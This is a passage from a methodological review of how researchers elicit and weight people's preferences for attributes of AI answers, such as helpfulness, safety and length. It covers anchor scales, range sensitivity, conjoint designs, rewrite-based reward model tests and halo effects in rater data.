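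Ordinary rating scales also have anchors, though researchers seldom call them that. If the guidelines describe what earns a 0 and what earns a 4, those descriptions fix the ends of the scale, and any weight on the attribute applies to the distance between them. Using the ratings directly as utilities also assumes that the steps are equal in value, so a 2 for correctness would have to be worth as much as an even chance of a 4 or a 0. But if a 2 means that one of two doses is wrong, most people would probably take the gamble even if the chance of a 4 were much lower than even.

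When the guidelines don't describe the ends of the scale, raters decide for themselves what the ends mean. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports a small study in which 42 people rated the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10 without being told what the ends meant. Afterward, 88% said they had compared the two with other restaurants they knew. Raters of AI answers may likewise compare them with other answers they have seen. A 4 could then change in meaning from one year to the next, as better models change what raters expect.

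Some evaluations compare every answer with a fixed baseline answer, often from an older model. This gives the scale a fixed point but no unit, so raters can say that a new answer is better than the baseline but not by how much. A second baseline of clearly different quality would supply the unit. Researchers could then ask raters what chance of getting the better baseline, instead of the worse one, would be as good as getting the new answer.

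### The worst level of harm

The weight of harmlessness depends heavily on the worst harm in the study. Suppose a helpful answer is worth 20 units more to a person than an unhelpful one. Compared with no harm, minor harm lowers the answer's value to them by 10 units, moderate harm by 60 and severe harm by 980. Assume that their utilities add, so these reductions don't depend on how helpful the answer is. Table D shows the weights that the anchor procedure would produce with each harm as the worst level.

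**Table D**

| Worst level of harm | Cost of that harm | Weight of harmlessness | Weight of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 33% | 67% |
| Moderate | 60 | 75% | 25% |
| Severe | 980 | 98% | 2% |

The person's values are the same in every row. All three pairs of weights are correct for their own ranges, so a claim that people give harmlessness a weight of 98% means little without a description of the worst harm.

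A weight measured over one range can give wrong results when it is used with another. Suppose developers measure the weights with severe harm as the worst level, then apply them to a set of answers in which the worst harm is minor. If they rescale the harm ratings in that set to run from 0 to 1, avoiding a minor harm counts 49 times as much as being helpful, when the person values it only half as much as being helpful. Training on these scores would teach a model to refuse whenever there was a risk of minor harm, although the person would accept that harm for a helpful answer.

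Severe anchors also make small harms hard to measure. With severe harm as the worst level, minor harm has a local value of 970/980, or about 0.99. To measure it, the researcher has to ask whether the person would accept a certain minor harm over a gamble with a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of severe harm. If the person sets the break-even chance of no harm at 98% instead of 99%, the measured loss from minor harm doubles, and if they round up to 100%, it drops to zero.

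Splitting the scale makes minor harm easier to judge. Its local value between no harm and moderate harm is 50/60, or about 0.83. One more gamble can then place moderate harm between no harm and severe harm.

### Range insensitivity

In theory, an attribute's weight relative to the others grows in proportion to its range, as long as each extra unit matters equally. But people in experiments adjust their weights too little, and sometimes not at all.

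Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students to weight the attributes of five apartments and of five sites for liquefied natural gas plants. Four students could not follow the instructions, which left 20. The researchers then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for the weights again. Break-ins, for example, ran from 0 to 20 a year in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The students failed to adjust their weights appropriately, even though the instructions had told them to take the ranges into account. In a second experiment, participants compared cars on two attributes. The researchers doubled the range of one and asked directly whether the weights should change, and most participants said no.

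Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared two ways of obtaining weights: asking people directly for the ratios between them and estimating them by regression. People adjusted their weights too little with both methods, but the regression procedure came closer to the theory. Their range sensitivity index is 0 if people don't adjust their weights and 1 if they adjust them fully. Monat reports that it ran from 0.17 to 0.75 in their experiment, with a mean of 0.34, though he also describes the typical adjustment as half of what the theory requires.

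Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments that tested three ways of asking for weights. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that weights respond more to the range when the task makes people compare a change in one attribute with a change in another. His results favour swing or trade-off questions over importance ratings, but trade-offs had another bias, giving the most important attribute a larger weight than either of the other methods did.

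Chen and colleagues' participants rated the importance of safety directly, at about 80 out of 100. Fischer found this method the least sensitive to an attribute's range, so it would be a mistake to use the 80 as a weight on any particular scale of harm.

Insensitivity to range can reverse a choice. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer who gives price 70% of the weight compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling the prices from 0 to 10 makes the $200 difference span the whole scale, so the cheapest car wins, although the most expensive one is better on mileage, performance and style. A full adjustment for the narrow range cuts the weight of price to about 18%, and the most expensive car wins easily. But with an index of 0.62, which Fischer found for swing weights, the weight of price would fall only to about 51%, and the cheapest car would still win by 5.07 points to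 4.94.

Monat also found such failures among his own participants. He compared swing weights with importance weights in a choice between televisions. Among participants whose two sets of weights favored different televisions, the median importance weight for price was 0.32, based on prices they had in mind that spanned about $1,600. Their median swing weight for price was also 0.32, although the televisions on offer differed in price by only $19.

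Monat concludes that researchers should let people set the ends of each scale from their own experience, with 0 for the worst level they can imagine or have met and 10 for the best. Researchers should then ask for ordinary importance weights, instead of asking people to adjust their weights to the range. This method did better than swing weights in two of his three experiments and equally well in the third. The experiments focused on choices between options that were close together on an important attribute, where insensitivity to range does the most damage. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results are less encouraging, because weights based on the range people had in mind were no better than weights based on other ranges.

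Monat's method is also less suited to harm from AI answers than to televisions. When his participants knew nothing about a product, they mostly based the ends of the scale on things they imagined. Few raters have seen an AI answer cause severe harm, so they would have to imagine the worst level too. If one rater imagined an insult and another a mass poisoning, the same weight would mean different things. Written anchors at least give everyone the same range, and swing questions make people more likely to pay attention to it.

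### When the weights depend on the reference

Even someone who adjusts perfectly to the range can get misleading weights if the attributes interact. The person in Table A gives the unhelpful, harmful answer a utility of 0. Making that answer helpful raises its utility to 10, making it safe raises it to 40, and doing both raises it to 100. With the worst answer as the reference, the scaling constants are therefore 10 for helpfulness and 40 for safety. Adding them gives a predicted utility of 50 for the helpful, safe answer, which is half its actual utility.

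If the best answer is the reference, helpfulness gets a constant of 100 − 40 = 60, because utility falls to 40 without it. Safety gets 100 − 10 = 90. Subtracting both constants from 100 predicts a utility of −50 for the worst answer, but its actual utility is 0.

The other two answers can also serve as references. The general formula starts from the utility of the reference answer **r** and adds the change in each attribute:

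$$u(\mathbf{x})=u(\mathbf{r})+\sum_i \lambda_i\,[\,v_i(x_i)-v_i(r_i)\,]$$

Table E applies this formula to each reference. In every row, the constants reproduce three of the four utilities, and the fourth is a prediction.

**Table E**

| Reference answer | Constant for helpfulness | Constant for safety | Answer predicted | Prediction | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, harmful | 10 | 40 | Helpful, safe | 50 | 100 |
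| Helpful, safe | 60 | 90 | Unhelpful, harmful | −50 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful | 10 | 90 | Unhelpful, safe | 90 | 40 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 60 | 40 | Helpful, harmful | 60 | 10 |

Every prediction is wrong by 50, which is the size of the interaction. Changing the reference only changes which answer is mispredicted. In the last two rows, the constants add up to 100, as they should for a sum, so a researcher who checked only the total would miss the error. But the third row puts the refusal at 90, close to the best answer, and the fourth puts the detailed instructions for a dangerous combination above the refusal.

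For the person in Table B, the constant for helpfulness changes sign, from −20 if the reference is harmful to 50 if the reference is safe. A swing question that only allows positive ratings could not record the −20.

If utility is a sum, the scaling constants are the same at every reference, so comparing them at two references tests this. With two attributes, the comparison takes no extra questions. The utilities of the helpful, harmful answer and the unhelpful, safe answer are the constants for the worst reference, and subtracting them from 100 gives the constants for the best one. Wang and colleagues' five attributes would need five more questions, each about an answer with one attribute at its worst and the others at their best. That would bring the total from 20 to 25, still far below 3,123.

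Sun and colleagues used a similar check for trade-offs. After a participant had matched two options that differed in two attributes, the researchers changed the third attribute from its worst level to its best in both options. They then asked whether the options still matched, as they should if the attributes add.

A small disagreement between references may be only error. Changing the yardstick moved Sun and colleagues' average weights by up to six points out of 100, so a gap of that size would be weak evidence of an interaction. The gaps of 50 in Table A are too large to be only error.

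Attitudes to risk can also cause a gap. Suppose a cautious person has attribute utilities of 40 and 60 that add, but demands a 50% chance of the best answer where 40% should be enough, and 70% where 60% should be. The constants from the worst reference are then 50 and 70, which add up to 120. From the best reference, they are 30 and 50. Caution of this kind makes the constants from the worst reference add up to too much. In Table A they add up to too little, which a taste for risk could explain but caution can't.

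The constants can agree even when utility isn't a sum. For example, helpfulness might be worth 20 points more when an answer is safe but 20 points less when it is concise. These interactions cancel when both attributes are at their best, so helpfulness would have the same constant at the worst and best references. Comparing the constants for every attribute makes such interactions easier to detect, but tests only the anchor levels. To check the levels in between, the researcher has to repeat some of the local gambles with the other attributes at different reference levels.

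Swing weights are less useful for the check because researchers usually divide them by their total. In Table A, constants of 10 and 40 become weights of 20% and 80%, while 60 and 90 become 40% and 60%. The weights still disagree, but each pair adds up to 100%, so neither looks wrong alone. If the two attributes matter equally, the disagreement disappears. For example, if the worst answer has utility 0, the two mixed answers 10 each, and the best answer 100, the constants are 10 and 10 from the worst reference and 90 and 90 from the best. Both pairs become 50% and 50%, although the interaction is 80 points.

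## Conjoint comparisons: inferring attribute values from choices between whole answers

Anchor questions are hard to answer because people have to find the gamble or trade-off that exactly matches an answer. In a conjoint comparison, they only have to choose which of two whole answers they prefer. The answers differ in several attributes at once, and the researcher uses many such choices to work out how much each attribute contributed.

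The method comes from market research. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) credits Green and Rao with bringing it into marketing, where early studies had people rate full descriptions of products. Louviere and Woodworth later replaced the ratings with choices, which are closer to what shoppers do.

### From choices to part-worths

The researcher first lists the attributes and their levels, such as two levels each of helpfulness and safety, then builds answers in which the levels vary independently, so that helpful and unhelpful answers are equally likely to be safe. People choose one answer from each pair they are shown, and the researcher fits a logit model to the choices.

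The logit model is the Bradley-Terry model with each answer's score broken into parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}=\sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})$$

Here *x*ᵢₖ is 1 if answer *i* has level *k* and 0 otherwise, and *β*ₖ is the part-worth of that level. One level of each attribute is the baseline, with a part-worth of 0, so an attribute with five levels has four part-worths to estimate. The fitted part-worths are the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

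Suppose people pick the more helpful answer 73% of the time when both answers are equally safe, and the safer one 88% of the time when both are equally helpful. The part-worths are then about 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. Because the part-worth for safety is larger by 1, the model predicts that people will choose a safe refusal over detailed but dangerous instructions 73% of the time. It also assigns helpfulness the same part-worth in harmful answers as in safe ones, unless the researcher adds an interaction term.

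Like all Bradley-Terry scores, part-worths depend on how consistently people choose. A less attentive group with the same values might pick the more helpful answer 62% of the time and the safer one 73% of the time, which would give part-worths of 0.5 and 1. The ratio is still 1 to 2, so ratios are safer to compare between groups than the part-worths themselves.

### What the AMCE averages over

Political scientists usually report a different number, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level *ℓ*₀ to a level *ℓ*. A profile is a combination of levels, one for each attribute. In symbols:

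$$\text{AMCE}=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\big[\bar Y(\ell,a)-\bar Y(\ell_0,a)\big]$$

*a* stands for the levels of the other attributes, and *π(a)* is how often the study uses that combination. *Ȳ* is a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over the people in the study and the competing profiles.

If the researcher randomises every attribute independently, the AMCE of helpfulness is the share of helpful profiles that people choose minus the share of unhelpful ones. Molitor and colleagues prove that an ordinary regression without interaction terms recovers this number even when the attributes interact, so the AMCE doesn't rely on additive preferences. When preferences aren't additive, the AMCE is still the correct average of the gains, but those gains may differ widely and the average changes with *π*.

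Average utilities also depend on the mix of answers in a study. The person in Table A values helpfulness at 10 points in a harmful answer and 60 in a safe one. If half the answers in a study are safe, the average effect of helpfulness is 35. If nine in ten are safe, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 55. Two research teams could question the same people without error, and one could report 35 and the other 55 because the first team wrote more harmful answers.

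An AMCE can change with the mix of answers in a study, even when the utilities are additive. Suppose the person in Table A always chooses the answer with the higher utility and tosses a coin if the utilities are equal. In a study with equal numbers of all four answers, they choose the helpful, safe answer 87.5% of the time, the refusal 62.5%, the helpful, harmful answer 37.5% and the unhelpful, harmful one 12.5%. The AMCE is 25 percentage points for helpfulness and 50 for safety. If nine in ten answers are safe, the AMCE of helpfulness rises to 41 points, because both answers in a pair are usually safe and the choice then depends on helpfulness. The person who always values helpfulness at 40 and safety at 60 has additive utilities but ranks the four answers in the same order, so they would make the same choices and produce the same AMCEs.

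For the person in Table B, the balanced study gives helpfulness an AMCE of zero, because helpfulness raises a safe answer's chance of being chosen by 25 points and lowers a harmful answer's chance by the same amount. The AMCE, which is the usual summary, would suggest that this person ignores helpfulness, even though they care about it in every answer they read.

*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) criticises researchers for tending to conclude from a narrow confidence interval around zero that an attribute doesn't matter. Such an interval shows only that the attribute's average effect is weak. The paper's examples include the 2014 article by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, which concluded that political candidates' income "does not matter much".

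A conditional AMCE avoids the problem by averaging only over profiles that have the same level of another attribute. For the person in Table B, it is +25 points among safe answers and −25 among harmful ones.

Averaging over people can also mislead. Suppose 60% of raters choose the safer answer and, when safety is tied, the shorter one, while the other 40% choose the longer answer and, when length is tied, the safer one. With length and safety evenly mixed, extra length lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points in the first group and raises it by 50 in the second. The AMCE is 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 50 = 5 points in favour of long answers, although most raters prefer short ones.

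### An interaction disguised as an attribute

To save effort, researchers often show people only some of the possible profiles. This can make an interaction between two attributes look like the value of a third.

Suppose a study adds length as a third attribute alongside helpfulness and safety, and participants have the utilities in Table A and don't care about length. Of the eight possible profiles, the researcher uses the four in which answers are long exactly when helpfulness and safety are both high or both low. The selection looks fair because no two attributes are correlated. Half the answers are long, as are half the helpful ones and half the safe ones.

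The two long answers have utilities of 0 and 100, which average 50. The two short answers have utilities of 10 and 40, which average 25. Length therefore seems to be worth 25 points. The long answers are one diagonal of Table A and the short answers are the other, so this difference is half the interaction of 50 and equals the gap between the two coin tosses in the gamble test.

The study estimates the value of helpfulness at 35, safety at 65 and length at 25. A sum of these values fits all four answers perfectly, so the data contain no sign of the mistake. Table F compares the sum with the true utilities of all eight answers.

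**Table F**

| Answer | In the study? | Predicted by the sum | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, harmful, long | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful, short | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Unhelpful, safe, short | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| Helpful, safe, long | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Unhelpful, harmful, short | No | −25 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful, long | No | 35 | 10 |
| Unhelpful, safe, long | No | 65 | 40 |
| Helpful, safe, short | No | 75 | 100 |

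A developer who trained a model on this sum would reward it for padding its refusals, since a long refusal scores 65 and a short one scores 40. The sum is also 25 points too low for the short version of the best answer.

If the researcher had picked the other four profiles, length would have appeared to reduce utility by 25 points. With all eight profiles, the estimated effect of length is zero. If the data are choices rather than utilities, the same distortion occurs on the log-odds scale, so its size depends on the interaction on that scale.

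### What better designs cost

The surest protection is to use every profile. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion on AI regulation, did this with three two-level attributes, which give eight profiles. Its 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs of proposals, and the researchers estimated how often people would choose each profile.

But the number of profiles grows quickly. Table G shows standard designs for six two-level attributes. The last column gives the smallest number of different pairs that links all the profiles, so that they can all be placed on one scale. Many people would have to judge each pair.

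**Table G**

| Profiles used | What the design can estimate | Fewest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Average effects, if no attributes interact | 7 |
| 16 | Average effects, even if attributes interact in pairs | 15 |
| 32 | Average effects and every two-attribute interaction | 31 |
| 64 | Everything, including interactions among three or more attributes | 63 |

With the 16-profile design, pairwise interactions don't bias the estimates of each attribute's average effect. But researchers can't use it to identify which pairs of attributes interact, because it mixes the pairwise interactions with one another. Both this design and the 32-profile design assume that no interaction involves three or more attributes. Attributes with more levels require even more interaction terms. For the five attributes in HelpSteer2, two-attribute interactions would add 160 terms to the 20 part-worths.

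Researchers can also choose every profile's attribute levels at random, as Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed. Long answers are then equally common among all four combinations of helpfulness and safety, apart from chance differences, so the interaction can't be mistaken for an effect of length. These chance differences become small only with a lot of data. Molitor and colleagues report that the middle half of published conjoint studies collected between 3,000 and 11,000 choices each.

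Checking the results along the way and stopping when an effect becomes significant can save money, but it raises the risk of finding an effect that isn't there. Molitor and colleagues simulated studies in which no attribute mattered and checked one effect after every ten respondents. By 2,500 respondents, the usual test had given a significant result in about 35% of the studies. Their own test, which allows for repeated checking, kept this below 5%. When there were real effects of moderate size, studies using their test could often stop with more than a quarter of the planned sample unused.

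Neither full nor randomised designs keep attributes uncorrelated if some combinations of attributes can't occur in an answer. For example, if the researcher has to leave out answers that are very helpful but completely wrong, helpfulness and correctness become correlated again.

### Choice experiments on chatbots

Most choice experiments on AI avoid that difficulty by describing a chatbot instead of showing its answers. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, surveyed 957 women at a hospital in Hebei Province, China. The survey described hypothetical chatbots that differed in accuracy (60% to 100%), ease of understanding, monthly cost (0 to 20 yuan), whether they collected background information, how practical their information was, and what topics they covered.

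These levels make 3,200 combinations, and the researchers used 25. They paired one, a fixed reference, with each of the other 24. Each woman saw six of these pairs and one repeat, and could also choose neither chatbot.

Very practical information had the largest part-worth, 1.085 above very impractical information. The next largest were 0.940 for 100% accuracy, relative to 60% accuracy, and 0.907 for information that was very easy to understand. The researchers calculated each attribute's share of importance by dividing its largest part-worth by the sum of the largest part-worths for all attributes. Practicality's share was 28.12% and accuracy's was 24.37%.

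The shares depend on the ranges of the attributes, as anchor weights do. Going from 90% to 100% accuracy added only 0.303. If 90% had been the lowest accuracy in the study and the women had chosen in the same way, accuracy's share would have fallen from 24.37% to about 9%.

The share for cost has a more serious problem. The researchers reported 2.46% and concluded that cost was relatively unimportant, but they calculated that share from a coefficient of −0.095, which is the effect of a single yuan. They also treat the coefficient as a per-yuan effect when they estimate willingness to pay, since 0.940/0.095 gives the roughly 10 yuan they report for full accuracy. Over the full range of 20 yuan, cost changes the score by 1.9, more than any other attribute. Recalculating the shares with 1.9 gives 34% for cost, 19% for practicality and 17% for accuracy.

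The study also can't show whether attributes interact. Practical advice is presumably worth less from a chatbot that is wrong 40% of the time, and following it might be dangerous. Testing every pair of attributes for interactions would require 132 extra terms if cost were treated as separate levels, far too many to estimate from 25 profiles. If there are interactions, some may be mixed into the reported part-worths, as in the example with length.

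In *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026) chose their features more systematically. They first showed 414 Americans 24 features, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least important in each set. The six features that scored highest within their categories went into a choice experiment, each with a low and a high level. The researchers reduced the 64 possible profiles to 24 pairs, and 268 people each chose between the chatbots in eight of the pairs.

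All six features made people more likely to choose a chatbot. The part-worths were 1.26 for reflective listening (restating what the user has said), 1.25 for checking for several symptoms, 1.09 for contact with a health community, 0.87 for follow-up support, 0.83 for detailed explanations, and 0.62 for a broader scope of help. If two chatbots differ only in reflective listening, its part-worth corresponds to a 78% chance of choosing the one that has it. The researchers also estimate that people would give up about two steps of scope for one step of reflective listening, but each feature had only one step, so nobody in the study could have made that trade.

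Angermayr and colleagues stress that people judge features in combination, and suggest that reflective listening and symptom checking may form "a single preferred value", but their results don't establish this. They tested whether the value of each feature depended on the respondent's communication preferences, and none of the 24 tests was significant after correction. They report no test of whether the value of one feature depended on another. The large part-worths for listening and symptom checking are what we would expect if people valued the two separately.

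In both experiments, people read labels such as "100% accuracy" or "reflective listening" and never saw a chatbot's answers. Labels make the attributes easy to vary independently, and participants know from them which chatbot is accurate. Someone reading a real answer has to notice an error before it can affect their choice. Labels can also be vague, and Angermayr and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the Augsburg participants got no definitions of the features. Neither experiment included harmfulness, so they couldn't measure how it changes the value of helpfulness.

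### Changing one attribute of a real answer

Researchers can measure the attributes of real answers and relate them to people's scores. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) did this and found that answers with more reasoning and nuance were more likely to get a person's highest score. Because the researchers didn't assign these attributes, the result may partly reflect other things nuanced answers have in common, such as length.

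Rewriting comes closer to a conjoint design. A researcher asks a language model to change only one attribute of an answer, then compares the two versions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses such rewrites to train reward models, but notes that they only approximate a change in a single attribute. Language models also tidy up grammar, adjust the tone or change the length without being asked.

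Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They first have a model add the attribute to an answer *y* that lacks it, then have it take the attribute out again. The original drops out of the comparison:

$$\delta = R(\text{first rewrite of } y)-R(\text{second rewrite of } y)$$

*R* is the score of an answer. For an answer that already has the attribute, the order is reversed. The estimated effect is the average of *δ* over many answers. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any other changes it tends to make should affect them equally and cancel out.

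To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model scored one of these reviews at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, adding more typos made the estimate from single rewrites worse, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

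Double rewriting also gave much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness for real reward models than simply comparing answers with and without each attribute did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mostly an artefact of these simple comparisons. This is also a reason for caution about the strong association that Chen and colleagues found between length and people's ratings, because the answers their participants rated differed in many other ways.

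Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and that they don't interact with the attribute in the score. Suppose a rewriter is asked to make the unhelpful, harmful answer about the two medicines more helpful, but also corrects the dangerous advice. For the person in Table A, utility rises from 0 to 100. The second rewrite makes the answer unhelpful again but keeps the correction, so utility falls to 40. A researcher would estimate the value of helpfulness at 100 points from the single rewrite and 60 from the double rewrite, but in the original answer it was worth only 10. The double rewrite removes the value of safety from the estimate, but it measures helpfulness in a safe answer instead of the harmful one the researcher started with.

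If the rewriter leaves safety unchanged, an interaction between helpfulness and safety does not distort the estimate. But the estimate is still an average, so it depends on how many of the original answers were safe. Reber and colleagues also calculate separate averages for answers that originally had the attribute and answers that lacked it, and find that these can differ substantially.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the behaviours that a reward model rewards without listing attributes in advance. It trains a language model, the explainer, to compare two answers and propose what gave one the higher score. It tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall. Requiring both changes guards against general polishing, which would tend to raise both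 scores. For one reward model, GPT-4o's proposals passed both checks 36% of the time, and those from the best of the trained explainers passed 48% of the time.

A proposal can fail because it is wrong or because of an interaction. For example, a reward model that scores answers as the person in Table B does could be used to compare the helpful, safe answer with the unhelpful, harmful one. Making the first answer unhelpful lowers its score from 100 to 50, as expected, but making the second helpful also lowers its score, from 20 to 0. The proposal fails, although helpfulness affects both scores.

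These methods measure what reward models score highly, which may differ from what people value. But Reber and colleagues note that their method also works when the judge compares two answers instead of scoring each, so a researcher could show human raters the first and second rewrites side by side and let them choose. Unlike a reward model, though, raters may miss a change the researcher intended, and their time costs far more than the roughly $60 Reber and colleagues spent on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

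### Language models in place of raters

Surveying people is expensive, so some researchers have language models answer the conjoint questions instead. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) gives a model a persona and a description of each option, then records its choice. The paper proposes using these choices to supplement human data.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested whether such synthetic respondents could replace people altogether. They used five language models to repeat six published conjoint studies on political topics, which included 13 experimental setups in total. They gave each synthetic respondent a real participant's demographic details and showed it the same profiles.

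The models came close to people on the simplest measure, how often the chosen profiles contained each attribute level. All five met the researchers' standard for this in all 13 setups. They did much worse on whole profiles. In three of the six studies, every model chose combinations that differed from people's by more than chance would explain. Where the researchers could match individual choices, no model predicted them well enough to meet the standard.

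The AMCEs usually had the right sign, but their typical error was frequently above 5 percentage points, which is about the size of a typical AMCE in published studies. Conditional AMCEs were even less accurate. Results also differed between language models, often by more than sampling error could explain.

These errors matter most when attributes interact. A synthetic respondent has to rank the two harmful answers correctly to distinguish the people in Tables A and B. A model could match the average popularity of safety and helpfulness and still get that ranking backwards.

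Hung and colleagues chose affordable models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so more capable ones might do better. But the original studies were published and widely cited, so their results may be in the models' training data. The researchers therefore treat the agreement on averages as an upper bound on how well these models would do in a new study. They still consider synthetic respondents useful for trying out a design before paying people to take part.

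## Whether raters can judge attributes separately

A researcher who writes the four answers about the two medicines already knows which are helpful and which are safe. When AI models write the answers, somebody has to rate how helpful and how safe each one is, and one rating may affect the other. This can happen whether or not the person's values interact. The person in Table A, whose values do interact, might still rate the attributes separately, giving the detailed, dangerous answer 4 out of 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety while thinking its helpfulness is worth little. Someone whose values add, with helpfulness always worth 40 points and safety 60, might be so alarmed by the danger in the same answer that they give it 1 for helpfulness.

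If a score for helpfulness partly reflects safety, any weight on that score is partly a weight on safety.

### How researchers collect attribute judgements

The most direct method is to ask raters for one score per attribute. *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in a series from NVIDIA, did this with the same five attributes that Wang and colleagues used a year later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons between whole answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two, but they didn't score individual attributes. The dataset also excludes potentially unsafe questions and answers, so its roughly 40,000 comparisons can't show how harm changes the value of helpfulness.

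Another method is to ask raters to compare answers on each attribute separately. In *Safe RLHF*, raters judged separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was safer. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected both judgements and a single overall preference for the same material, and reports that models trained on the separate judgements were significantly safer. However, the researchers used ordinary RLHF for the overall preferences and the Safe RLHF training method for the separate judgements, so the improvement could come from the training method rather than the questions.

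Researchers can also ask people how important each attribute is to them, without showing any answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries this question, then had them talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. PRISM lets researchers compare what people say they value with the answers they rate highly.

### Agreement between raters

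Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they made a single judgement covering both. The raw rates overstate agreement, because two people guessing at random would agree half the time. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, the rates are about 38% for helpfulness, 33% for safety and 23% for the single judgement. The researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the single ones.

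The difference may arise partly because raters agree about the attributes but weigh them differently. Two people can agree that one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, and still disagree about which is better overall. The higher agreement rates also suggest that raters treated helpfulness and safety as different questions. If they had answered both from the same overall impression, we would expect them to agree about as often as they did on the single judgement.

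High agreement doesn't prove that raters kept the attributes apart, because people who share a bias also agree. Agreement can also be high because of how researchers clean the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had already kept only the three judgements of each pair of answers that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart. If five people gave −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the researchers would keep the 1 and both 2s and record that the second answer was better, although two of the five people preferred the first.

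A developer who filters raters only for consistency may also end up with stricter judgements of harm. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the more consistent half of their raters scored harm 13.19 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. With the small numbers of raters typical of RLHF, removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

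### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or their judgement of one attribute, influences their ratings of the others. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. In a dataset, it can look like a correlation between attributes, and it can hide an interaction or look like one.

Suppose the person who always values helpfulness at 40 and safety at 60 rates each attribute from 0 to 100, and each rating falls halfway between the attribute's true level (0 or 100) and the utility of the whole answer.

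**Table H**

| Answer | Utility | Rated helpfulness | Rated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful, harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmful | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Helpful, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If all four kinds of answer are equally common, helpfulness and safety are uncorrelated, but their ratings have a correlation of 0.61. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that helpful answers tend to be safe.

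The same habit can hide an interaction. In the order of Table H, the person in Table A would give helpfulness ratings of 0, 55, 20 and 100 and safety ratings of 0, 5, 70 and 100. Suppose a researcher uses the first three answers to work out how much utility each rating point adds, then predicts the fourth answer's utility by adding the contributions of the two attributes. The prediction is 67, but the true utility is 100. With accurate ratings, the prediction would have been 50. The error is 33 instead of 50 because the ratings already include part of the interaction.

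A halo can also create a false interaction when ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose raters use a 0-to-4 scale and add a point to the helpfulness rating of every safe answer. Harmful answers that deserve 3 and 4 get those ratings, but safe answers that deserve 3 and 4 both get 4. The same improvement in helpfulness then raises the rating of a harmful answer but not of a safe one.

It is hard to tell how much of this happens in real data. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.853 in *HelpSteer* and 0.943 in Wang and colleagues' dataset. A halo effect could produce these correlations, but so could models that are good at both, or raters who reasonably think that a wrong answer can't help anyone. Whatever the cause, the two scores have too little independent variation to separate the attributes easily. In Wang and colleagues' data, the difference between an answer's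 helpfulness and correctness scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points on the 0-to-4 scale.

*HelpSteer* also reports a regression in which correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity all contributed significantly to helpfulness. This doesn't rule out a halo effect, because a good overall impression would raise the helpfulness score along with the others.

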